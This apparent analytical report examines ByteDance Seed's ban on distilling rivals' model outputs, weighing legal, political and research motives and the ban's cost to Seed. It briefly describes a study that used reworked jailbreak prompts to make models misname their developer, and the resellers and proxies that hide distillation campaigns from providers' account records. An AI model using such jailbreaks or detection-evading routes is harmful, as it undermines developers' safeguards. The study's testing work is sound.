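Hu writes that almost everyone in the industry at first attributed the decision to TikTok. No other Chinese AI company under discussion has a foreign business as large as TikTok, or one that Washington has already threatened to shut down. According to Shopifreaks, ByteDance still runs TikTok's commercial business worldwide, although it sold most of the American data-security operation in 2025.

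The timing of Seed's earlier debates fits this explanation better than most of the coverage suggests. TikTok went offline in the United States on the weekend of 18 January 2025, under a law that required ByteDance to sell it, and DeepSeek released R1 the following Monday. Seed researchers then proposed training on American models' answers, during one of the worst weeks in the company's history. When they tried again around the end of 2025, ByteDance was completing the sale. An executive worried about Washington would have refused both times, well before anyone mentioned sanctions for distillation.

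Luo's sources nevertheless said TikTok's future carried "almost zero" weight in the decision. Pekingnology describes them as people familiar with ByteDance's internal deliberations, so they should know more about the decision than people merely "close to the company". But "almost zero" is a strong claim about Zhang's private reasoning.

Liang Rubo, the chief executive, denied the TikTok explanation on 6 August at ByteDance's half-yearly staff meeting. 银杏科技, a Chinese technology column, quotes him as saying that he had seen an outside report the day before that ByteDance insisted on developing its own models because of external pressure, and calling this a wild guess. He said the real reason was that the company wanted the team to delay gratification and lay good technical foundations, which mattered for achieving artificial general intelligence in the long run. Yicai, a Chinese business news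 outlet, reported the denial that afternoon.

Liang was rejecting a stronger claim than The Information had made. A company can have a research reason for its policy and still be glad that the policy avoids trouble with the US government. He also had good reasons to deny the charge whether or not it was true, because Chinese staff and the Chinese government would have disliked hearing that American officials were deciding how ByteDance trained its models. Luo's sources may have had the company's approval to talk, in which case their "almost zero" adds little to Liang's denial.

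The scope of the ban is better evidence that TikTok was not the main reason. As Hu argues, a company that only wanted to avoid American accusations could have accepted the researchers' compromise and let them use K3.

Even so, K3 carried some political risk. If Kratsios was right that K3 had learned from Claude, a Seed model trained on K3's answers would have learned from Claude indirectly, and it might show some of the same habits of phrasing. An American investigator who found them could hardly tell whether ByteDance had distilled Claude directly or through K3. American officials had also come to define the offence broadly. The September advisory accuses Moonshot of distilling several models, including GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The advisory came out after ByteDance's decision, but a cautious lawyer could have anticipated such a broad definition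 in July.

A blanket ban is also easier to explain to 2,000 researchers, and to a congressional committee, than a list of permitted teacher models that changes with every release. The ban on distilling open-weight models could therefore still have a political motive. But politics alone seems insufficient to explain it, because distilling K3 would have brought Seed a large and immediate gain, and the risk was fairly remote.

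### What a 2023 date rules out

ByteDance imposed the ban in 2023, so the 2026 sanction threats cannot have been the original cause. The Next Web concludes that ByteDance had either "unusual foresight or a genuine research position", but this omits the most ordinary explanation, that ByteDance had to comply with OpenAI's terms.

ByteDance appears to have written the April 2023 rule to satisfy those terms, since the rule covered only GPT and did not restrict evaluation. If ByteDance had been worried that learning from rivals would spoil its research, it would have had no reason to limit the rule to GPT. That December, ByteDance described the rule as a compliance measure and gave no research argument for it.

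Concern about TikTok could have been part of ByteDance's motive even in 2023. In March of that year the Biden administration demanded that ByteDance's owners sell their stakes in TikTok or risk a ban, and on 23 March a House committee questioned TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, for about five hours. ByteDance adopted the rule within weeks. A report at that time that it had misused an American company's technology, AI or otherwise, would have been very unwelcome.

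The two businesses were also closer than they later appeared. A Caijing article from April 2023, reposted by Wenxuecity (2023), describes Zhu Wenjia as both the person chiefly responsible for ByteDance's large model and the head of TikTok's product technology. It also says that one of the model's main uses would be to improve search in TikTok or in Douyin, its Chinese counterpart. So the head of the team that issued the rule would have known about TikTok's troubles first-hand. The projects had apparently moved apart by December, when Heath's article, in the copy kept by techyes (2023), said that Project Seed ran on servers in China and had nothing to do with TikTok, "at least for now".

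No source connects TikTok with the April rule, though. In the spring of 2023, American politicians were worried about TikTok's data and its influence on users, and weren't asking how ByteDance trained chatbots. The risk of losing access to OpenAI's models would explain the rule much more directly.

The 2023 date also does not explain why ByteDance widened the ban three years later. Companies often keep a rule after the original reason for it has faded, or extend it for a new reason. Sanctions could not have caused the April 2023 rule, but they could have influenced the 2026 policy. The articles that treat the two as one decision miss this difference.

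### Zhu Wenjia's case against distillation

ByteDance gave its fullest reasons on 3 December 2026, when Zhu spoke at a ceremony for the winners of its research scholarships. Zhu had led Project Seed in 2023, so he was well placed to explain both the rule and the policy. 邓 and 张 describe the speech as the first time anyone in Seed's management had publicly explained the team's technical thinking.

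Zhu's first argument was that distillation will become less effective. He expects models' reasoning traces to become harder to read because models will do more of their reasoning in latent space, the lists of numbers they compute internally before writing a word. The traces that remain may be strange. If a teacher model that now writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning about a problem later writes only 900 and does the rest internally, the student model will have a tenth as much text to learn from, and the missing part may include important steps.

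Seed has been working on such models itself. Ouro, a family of small models it released in 2025, passes each token through the same layers several times, so it computes for longer without writing more. A later design, Recycler, feeds a model's internal state back into it to reduce what is lost when the model puts its reasoning into words. 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an architecture similar to Ouro's. Zhu's forecast therefore has some basis but is unproven, and it is a stronger reason for Seed to expect less from distillation in future than to refuse it now. Kratsios had also predicted that distillation wouldn't last, but his reason was that American companies would get better at stopping it.

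Zhu called the loss of feedback the more important argument. If a team adds several trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data in post-training, he said, the model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell how good its pretraining was or which part of the work produced the improvement.

Suppose Seed is choosing between two ways of pretraining a model, A and B, and tests each on 2,000 questions. After post-training on Seed's own data, A gets 50% right and B gets 56%. After post-training on a rival's answers, A gets 71% and B gets 72%, because the rival's answers have taught both models much of what A had missed. Chance alone makes such scores vary, and the typical size of that variation in the difference between two scores is

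$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of correct answers and $n$ is the number of questions. It is about 1.6 percentage points in the comparison on Seed's own data and 1.4 in the comparison on distilled data. A gap of six points is nearly four times the chance variation, so the team can be confident that B is better. A gap of one point could easily be luck. Both distilled models are much better than either of the others, and the team has lost the information it needed to make the next one better still.

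This is a serious argument, but a careful team could avoid much of the problem. It could test the models before adding the distilled data, or pay for a second post-training run without it. It could also compare pretraining losses, which distilled data added later can't affect. Zhu himself used that measure in the speech when he said the loss of Seed's internal models had fallen fairly quickly in 2026. But loss on raw text doesn't fully predict how well a model will reason after post-training, and a team under pressure to release a model may not pay for a version it never intends to use.

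Zhu then said that a team that never acquires a coherent method and the experience that goes with it loses the chance to explore and has little basis for innovation. According to 邓 and 张, he tied this to not knowing how the distilled data had been made. That knowledge could be valuable. In the transcript of the speech that 王 published, Zhu says that making 100 trillion tokens of synthetic data may require generating 1,000 trillion. On that estimate, a lab discards nine tokens for every one it keeps. Someone who collects its model's answers gets some of the data the lab kept but learns nothing about how the lab chose it.

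Other research arguments have circulated in ByteDance's defence. 钛媒体 attributes to Zhang the view that distillation can bring a model close to its rivals but never past them, and adds that a student model may take on the preferences of another company's reward model. Zhu argued more cautiously that a team which relies on distillation will find it hard to learn how to overtake the teacher model, without claiming that a distilled model never can.

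Zhu's reasons don't establish why ByteDance acted in 2023. Reasoning traces can't have been the issue that April, since chatbots hardly produced any at the time. The arguments about feedback and method would already have applied, but ByteDance mentioned neither when it explained the rule that year. Zhu was also speaking to young researchers whom ByteDance would like to hire, at a time when it needed to explain why its language models were behind. To that audience, wanting to learn to do the work independently would sound better than following legal advice.

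### Weighing the motives

Zhu's argument about feedback predicts the scope of the 2026 policy better than the other explanations do. It applies equally to K3 and Claude, since Seed knows as little about why Moonshot's answers are good as it does about why Anthropic's are. It also explains why Seed is allowed to distill its own models, since a team that made the teacher's data knows how it was made. A fear of sanctions or lawsuits would explain a ban on distilling American closed models, but it does not easily explain the rest of the policy.

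Hu reports that some people in the industry see the announcement as an attempt to win admiration, and 钛媒体 asks whether it is a fig leaf for failing to catch up. ByteDance did benefit from the publicity. But Zhang was speaking at an internal meeting, and the company had reportedly already turned down two requests without telling anyone. He had also used similar language years earlier. 银杏科技 notes that in a 2016 interview he named delayed gratification first among his own qualities.

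ByteDance also has a commercial interest in the principle. Nearly all its language models are closed, so it could object more credibly to a company distilling Doubao if it didn't distill other companies' models itself. Nobody at ByteDance has given this as a reason for the ban.

OpenAI's terms are by far the most likely motive for the April 2023 ban, and concern about TikTok at most made ByteDance more careful about following them. The research reasons probably came first for the 2026 policy. Hu similarly concludes that TikTok may have been one reason but not the main one, and leaves readers to decide how much to discount the company's own account. Still, "almost zero" is hard to believe, given that TikTok had been switched off in ByteDance's largest Western market 18 months earlier. American pressure probably made it easier for Zhang to refuse Claude and GPT as teachers, but it is a much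 weaker explanation for his refusal of K3, the decision his researchers were contesting in July.

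## Whether the ban has held and what it has cost

Nobody outside ByteDance has shown that Seed trained on a rival's outputs after 2023, and nobody has ruled it out. Bianews reported on 6 August 2026 that analysts immediately pointed out that such a promise would be hard for outsiders to check. An outsider could compare the answers of ByteDance's models with a rival's, ask the models who made them, review what rival companies have found in their account records, or try to audit the training data.

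### Comparing answers

The most direct outside test of a ByteDance model is *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (January 2025), in which Lee, Zhou and colleagues put the same questions to Doubao-Pro-32k and ten other models. A language model then rated how closely each answer resembled GPT-4o's, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar). Doubao had the second-lowest average, which Lee and colleagues took as a sign of little distillation.

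| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o, all questions | Similarity to GPT-4o, maths only | Overlap in two-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Pro-32k | 3.72 | 4.13 | 0.216 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 4.11 | 0.189 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 | 4.40 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 4.13 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 4.34 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, earlier version | 4.24 | 4.31 | 0.269 |

Doubao's good result depends on the questions and the measure of similarity. On maths, Doubao resembled GPT-4o as much as DeepSeek-V3 did, and its wording also overlapped with GPT-4o's about as much as DeepSeek-V3's did.

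Another result in the study casts doubt on its method. DeepSeek openly distilled six small models from R1, but on the same maths questions their similarity to R1 was only 3.24 to 3.78, lower than Doubao's similarity to GPT-4o. The distilled models may have scored lower because long reasoning answers vary more, but a measure that misses six confirmed cases of distillation can't rule it out for Doubao.

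Lee and colleagues also tried to trick the models into misidentifying themselves. They put 50 questions about who had developed the model into jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, and kept reworking the prompts that succeeded. Doubao and Claude gave almost no suspicious answers. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus gave the most.

Developers can train a model not to misidentify itself, though. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model identified itself as another company's model in about 21% of attempts, compared with 0.1% for the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as designed for distillation from GPT, mostly named Microsoft as its developer, sometimes together with OpenAI. Doubao is also a finished chatbot, so its clean record could reflect the same kind of training.

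### Wrong names and contaminated web text

A lab whose model gives the wrong name didn't necessarily train it on a rival's output on purpose, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot text. Suppose a lab crawls 20 trillion tokens and chatbots wrote one in every thousand. The lab has then collected 20 billion tokens of chatbot text, more than 700 times the roughly 26 million in Alpaca's training set, without sending any requests to a rival. On some of those pages, a chatbot will introduce itself as ChatGPT, and a model trained on them may learn to do the same.

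Anthropic accuses others of distilling Claude, but its own model has also misidentified itself. In May 2026, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.8, developers asked the model in Chinese what it was, and it answered that it was Qwen, according to Hu. Others got it to say DeepSeek. In ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a public set of model tests, Opus 4.8 identified itself correctly every time in English, 95.5% of the time across ten languages, and only 67.3% of the time in simplified Chinese. More than half of its mistakes named DeepSeek, although the popular account mentions only Qwen.

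*Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* concludes that the public evidence proves only that the model sometimes misnamed itself in Chinese. It remained unknown whether Anthropic had used Qwen's outputs. Hu reports that most technical people attributed the errors to Chinese web pages, which is by far the most likely explanation. In the same ZenMux tests, Anthropic's three later 5.5 models never got their names wrong.

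Many models also give a wrong name occasionally. *who do llms self identify as* asked 190 models short identity questions, and about 60% of them gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. How often a model gives a wrong name therefore matters more than a single screenshot of it doing so. In *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, 38 of 102 models named a different model, and the rate reached 39% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 77% for a version of DeepSeek V3.2. That survey left out ByteDance's Seed models because every available provider added hidden instructions to the prompt, and such instructions often include the model's name.

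Even a high rate of claims to be Claude can mislead. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in 4 of 10 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. In a concurrent study, Greenblatt traced most such answers to one phrasing of the question.

Bayes' rule shows how little one of these tests can settle. If $D$ means that a lab distilled a rival, $N$ that it didn't, and $E$ is the result of the test, then

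$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model was distilled, and that 80% of distilled models and 50% of others give a wrong name at least once. A wrong name then raises the probability of distillation to 62%, while a result with no wrong names lowers it to 29%. Now suppose the labs have trained their models to give the right name, so that only 2% of distilled models and 1% of others ever give a wrong one. A result with no wrong names then leaves the probability at almost 50%. Doubao's result in Lee and colleagues' test is probably closer to the second case, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Seed's 2026 models.

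### Account records

A provider's records are better evidence, because they show what someone asked for and when. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) used them to accuse three Chinese labs in February, and in September the company extended its accusations to seven. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of the seven: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (another name for Z.ai) and Xiaomi. The other two are probably MiniMax and StepFun, which the American security agencies also named, but this is a guess.

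A large ByteDance campaign against Claude would have had a good chance of appearing on Anthropic's September list. The list named Xiaomi, a phone maker, over some 400,000 exchanges in 20 days, or about 20,000 a day, compared with roughly 1.6 million a day for Alibaba. Anthropic could evidently detect fairly small campaigns and was willing to accuse a company that few people would call a leading AI lab. This weakens the suggestion in 钛媒体's August article that Anthropic may have left ByteDance alone because Seed's language models were too weak to worry it.

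A provider's records identify only the account, which may belong to an intermediary. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe resellers that automatically hide the user's identity, proxies known as "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions that whole teams of developers share. The records also don't cover open-weight models that a lab runs on its own servers, and they can't show whether ByteDance trains on the GPT answers it buys through Microsoft.

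ByteDance tightened its staff's access to outside AI tools in November 2026, but to keep its own secrets from rivals rather than to keep rivals' answers out of its models, as the distillation ban does. *字节跳动被指限制员工使用外部AI 知情人士回应* (快科技, 2026) reports that the company blocked such tools from all code and documents at its L4 confidentiality level, and barred staff from using personal accounts for Claude or OpenAI's Codex on that material. Hong Dingkun, a technology vice-president, told staff that leaks of material at level L3 or above would have very serious consequences. Employees may still use personal accounts with public information and outside work. The limits may make it a little harder for a researcher to collect Claude's answers, but nobody has given that as their purpose.

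### Seed's published models and training data

An audit of the training data would be the best check on whether the ban has held. The auditor would need the data and a record of where each file came from, since comparing texts alone has the same problems as ByteDance's own similarity test in 2023. ByteDance doesn't publish this information even for its open-weight models. The European Open Source AI Index found no data sources for Seed-OSS-36B, only the parameters and the code for running it.

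ByteDance Seed released two versions of the Seed-OSS-36B base model, one trained with synthetic instruction data (questions and tasks with model-written answers) and one without. The synthetic data improved scores on most benchmarks, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release*, and Seed made that version the standard one. The other version has its own page, *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn*.

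Seed's worry that such data could affect later research resembles what Zhu argued in December 2026, but Seed kept the data in its main version. ByteDance may have generated those instructions with its own models, which its policy allows, or with someone else's. The version without them may also contain chatbot text, since Seed removed only the instructions it had deliberately added, and its training data would still have included AI-written pages from the web.

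The two base models offer outsiders an unusually good test, because neither has had the later training that teaches a chatbot its name. Anyone could run Lee and colleagues' identity questions on both. If only the version trained with synthetic data claimed to be GPT, that data would be the likely cause. If both claimed it at the same rate, the web would be the more likely source. The result would apply to a 36-billion-parameter model from 2025, not to the models behind Doubao.

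*Seed-Coder* (2025), a ByteDance paper about a programming model with 8 billion parameters, offers a more direct lead. It describes preparing the model for reinforcement learning by training it on thousands of "collected" reasoning traces, which it calls distillation data. Using more of this data improved the model's performance, but the researchers kept the amount small so that the model would explore its own ways of solving problems. The description of this step doesn't name the teacher, which could have been another Seed model or R1. Using R1's traces wouldn't have broken the April 2023 rule, but it would be hard to reconcile with ByteDance's refusal in January 2025 to train on rivals' answers.

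No government or rival company appears to have made a specific accusation against Seed since the 2023 affair. That makes a large campaign to distill Claude unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against Seed having used GPT or open-weight models.

### Seed's position in 2026

The ban's effect on ByteDance's competitive position is easier to see, at least in outline. At the staff meeting on 6 August 2026, Liang Rubo admitted that the gap between ByteDance's language models and the leading foreign ones had widened. Nine days later, 钛媒体 reported that Seed 2.1 Pro ranked 21st among language models worldwide, far below Kimi K3 in second place and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max in fourth. The article doesn't identify the ranking, and rank can exaggerate the gap, because many models may have similar scores and one lab may hold several places. The article also describes Seed as about half a year behind.

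ByteDance had planned to release its next main model, Doubao 2.2, in August. The Chinese technology publication 白鲸实验室 first reported the delay in an exclusive that 钛媒体 republished on 31 August as *独家｜字节豆包2.2推迟发布，Coding疯狂补课*. IT之家's *消息称字节跳动豆包大模型2.2将推迟发布，原计划8月推出* (2026) relayed the report on 30 August and cited people close to the company, who said ByteDance wanted more pretraining and post-training to improve programming, tool use, and the ability to work as an agent. By the end of the year, ByteDance hoped to make an impression in programming comparable to that of K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

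Neither report attributes the delay to the ban. But the data Seed's researchers requested in July would have helped with almost exactly the abilities Doubao 2.2 lacked, and ByteDance could probably have released a passable version sooner with it.

Doubao 2.2 still hadn't appeared by 7 December, more than three months late, according to 钛媒体. ByteDance had upgraded Seed's 2.1 Pro model in September, while Moonshot had moved on to Kimi K3.1 Pro, MiniMax to M4 and Z.ai to GLM-5.4. In his speech that month Zhu conceded that a clear gap remained between ByteDance and labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhang reportedly told an internal meeting in November that catching up fully with the world's best technology might take until 2029 or 2030.

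The weaker model hasn't driven Doubao's users away. The app had 419 million monthly users in September, up from 345 million in March. Business customers seem to have been more demanding. In late October and November, ByteDance opened its workplace product, Doubao Work, to models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. It now offers customers models that its own researchers aren't allowed to distill, and those models' answers will presumably pass through its systems every day. Outsiders also can't check whether the company keeps those answers out of Seed's training data.

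### A larger model instead

ByteDance's alternative to distillation is to train a much bigger model. In August, 钛媒体 reported that the Financial Times had found ByteDance was pretraining one with up to 10 trillion parameters, over three times as many as K3's 2.8 trillion. The run was at an early stage, would probably take three to six months, and might not lead to a release. Xiang Liang, who leads Seed's foundation-model work, was in charge. Zhu confirmed in December only that the next generation would be significantly larger.

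A bigger model needs more data as well as more chips. 钛媒体 cites DeepMind's Chinchilla study from 2022, which found that training data should grow in step with the number of parameters. The computing needed for pretraining, $C$, is roughly proportional to the parameters $N$ multiplied by the training tokens $D$:

$$C \propto N \times D$$

A model with 3.6 times as many parameters as K3 and 3.6 times as much data would take about 13 times as much computing. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case the computing ratio depends on how many each model uses. If K3 had used 30 trillion tokens, the larger model would need around 107 trillion. Zhang told staff in November that data was still the main problem Seed had to solve. He has ruled out one source by forbidding distillation, so Seed must buy the rest of its data or produce it itself.

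ByteDance can pay for much of this. Bloomberg reported in May that managers were considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, about four times the 2025 figure, according to 邓 and 张. In September ByteDance secured banks' support for a $29.6 billion loan. Only part of that money should count as a cost of the ban, because ByteDance would need huge data centres to serve Doubao's users and pretrain its own models even if it distilled.

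ByteDance also can't buy the chips that American export rules keep from China. It did all of Seed-OSS's pretraining on Chinese-made chips and expects to train larger models on them, as Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reports. That shows the chips work for pretraining, but a 10-trillion-parameter model would be nearly 280 times the size of Seed-OSS-36B. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, has acknowledged that it can't yet meet domestic demand. ByteDance's own chips have reportedly fallen short of expectations, though it designed them mainly for running models.

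### How much of the gap comes from the ban

The ban explains little of the gap between Seed and the American leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic took the lead without a stronger rival to copy. Yicai Global reports that Seed's management credits them with an early lead in research experience, engineering and resources, and better chips have helped them extend it. Seed had also caught up with GPT-4o, by its own assessment, at the end of 2024, while the April 2023 ban was in force.

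Limited access to chips is a poor explanation for why Seed ranks behind Moonshot, which faces the same export controls and had fewer resources. Distillation may explain it, since American officials accuse both Moonshot and Alibaba of it and both companies' models rank above Seed's. But if Kratsios was right that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia servers, Moonshot had more computing power than it appeared to, and K3 is weaker evidence that a lab can make up for missing chips with a rival's data.

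Hu thinks the leading Chinese models owe their advances mainly to better post-training, new architectures and the labs' own reinforcement learning. Seed could have fallen behind on all of these whether or not it obeyed the ban. Seed also had organisational problems. ByteDance dismissed the head of its language-model team over a compliance matter in June 2025, and until August 2026 Seed's text, code and vision groups each had their own data and post-training staff. ByteDance has since merged that work into four departments, which suggests it thought the old structure was holding the models back.

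The ban probably delayed Seed by some months in programming and tool use, where a rival's traces help most, and accounts for a modest part of its gap with Moonshot and Alibaba. Measuring the effect reliably would require training a Seed model both with and without those traces. ByteDance could still reverse the ban. Claude would be harder to distill than it was in July. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. ByteDance could still download K3's parameters for free.
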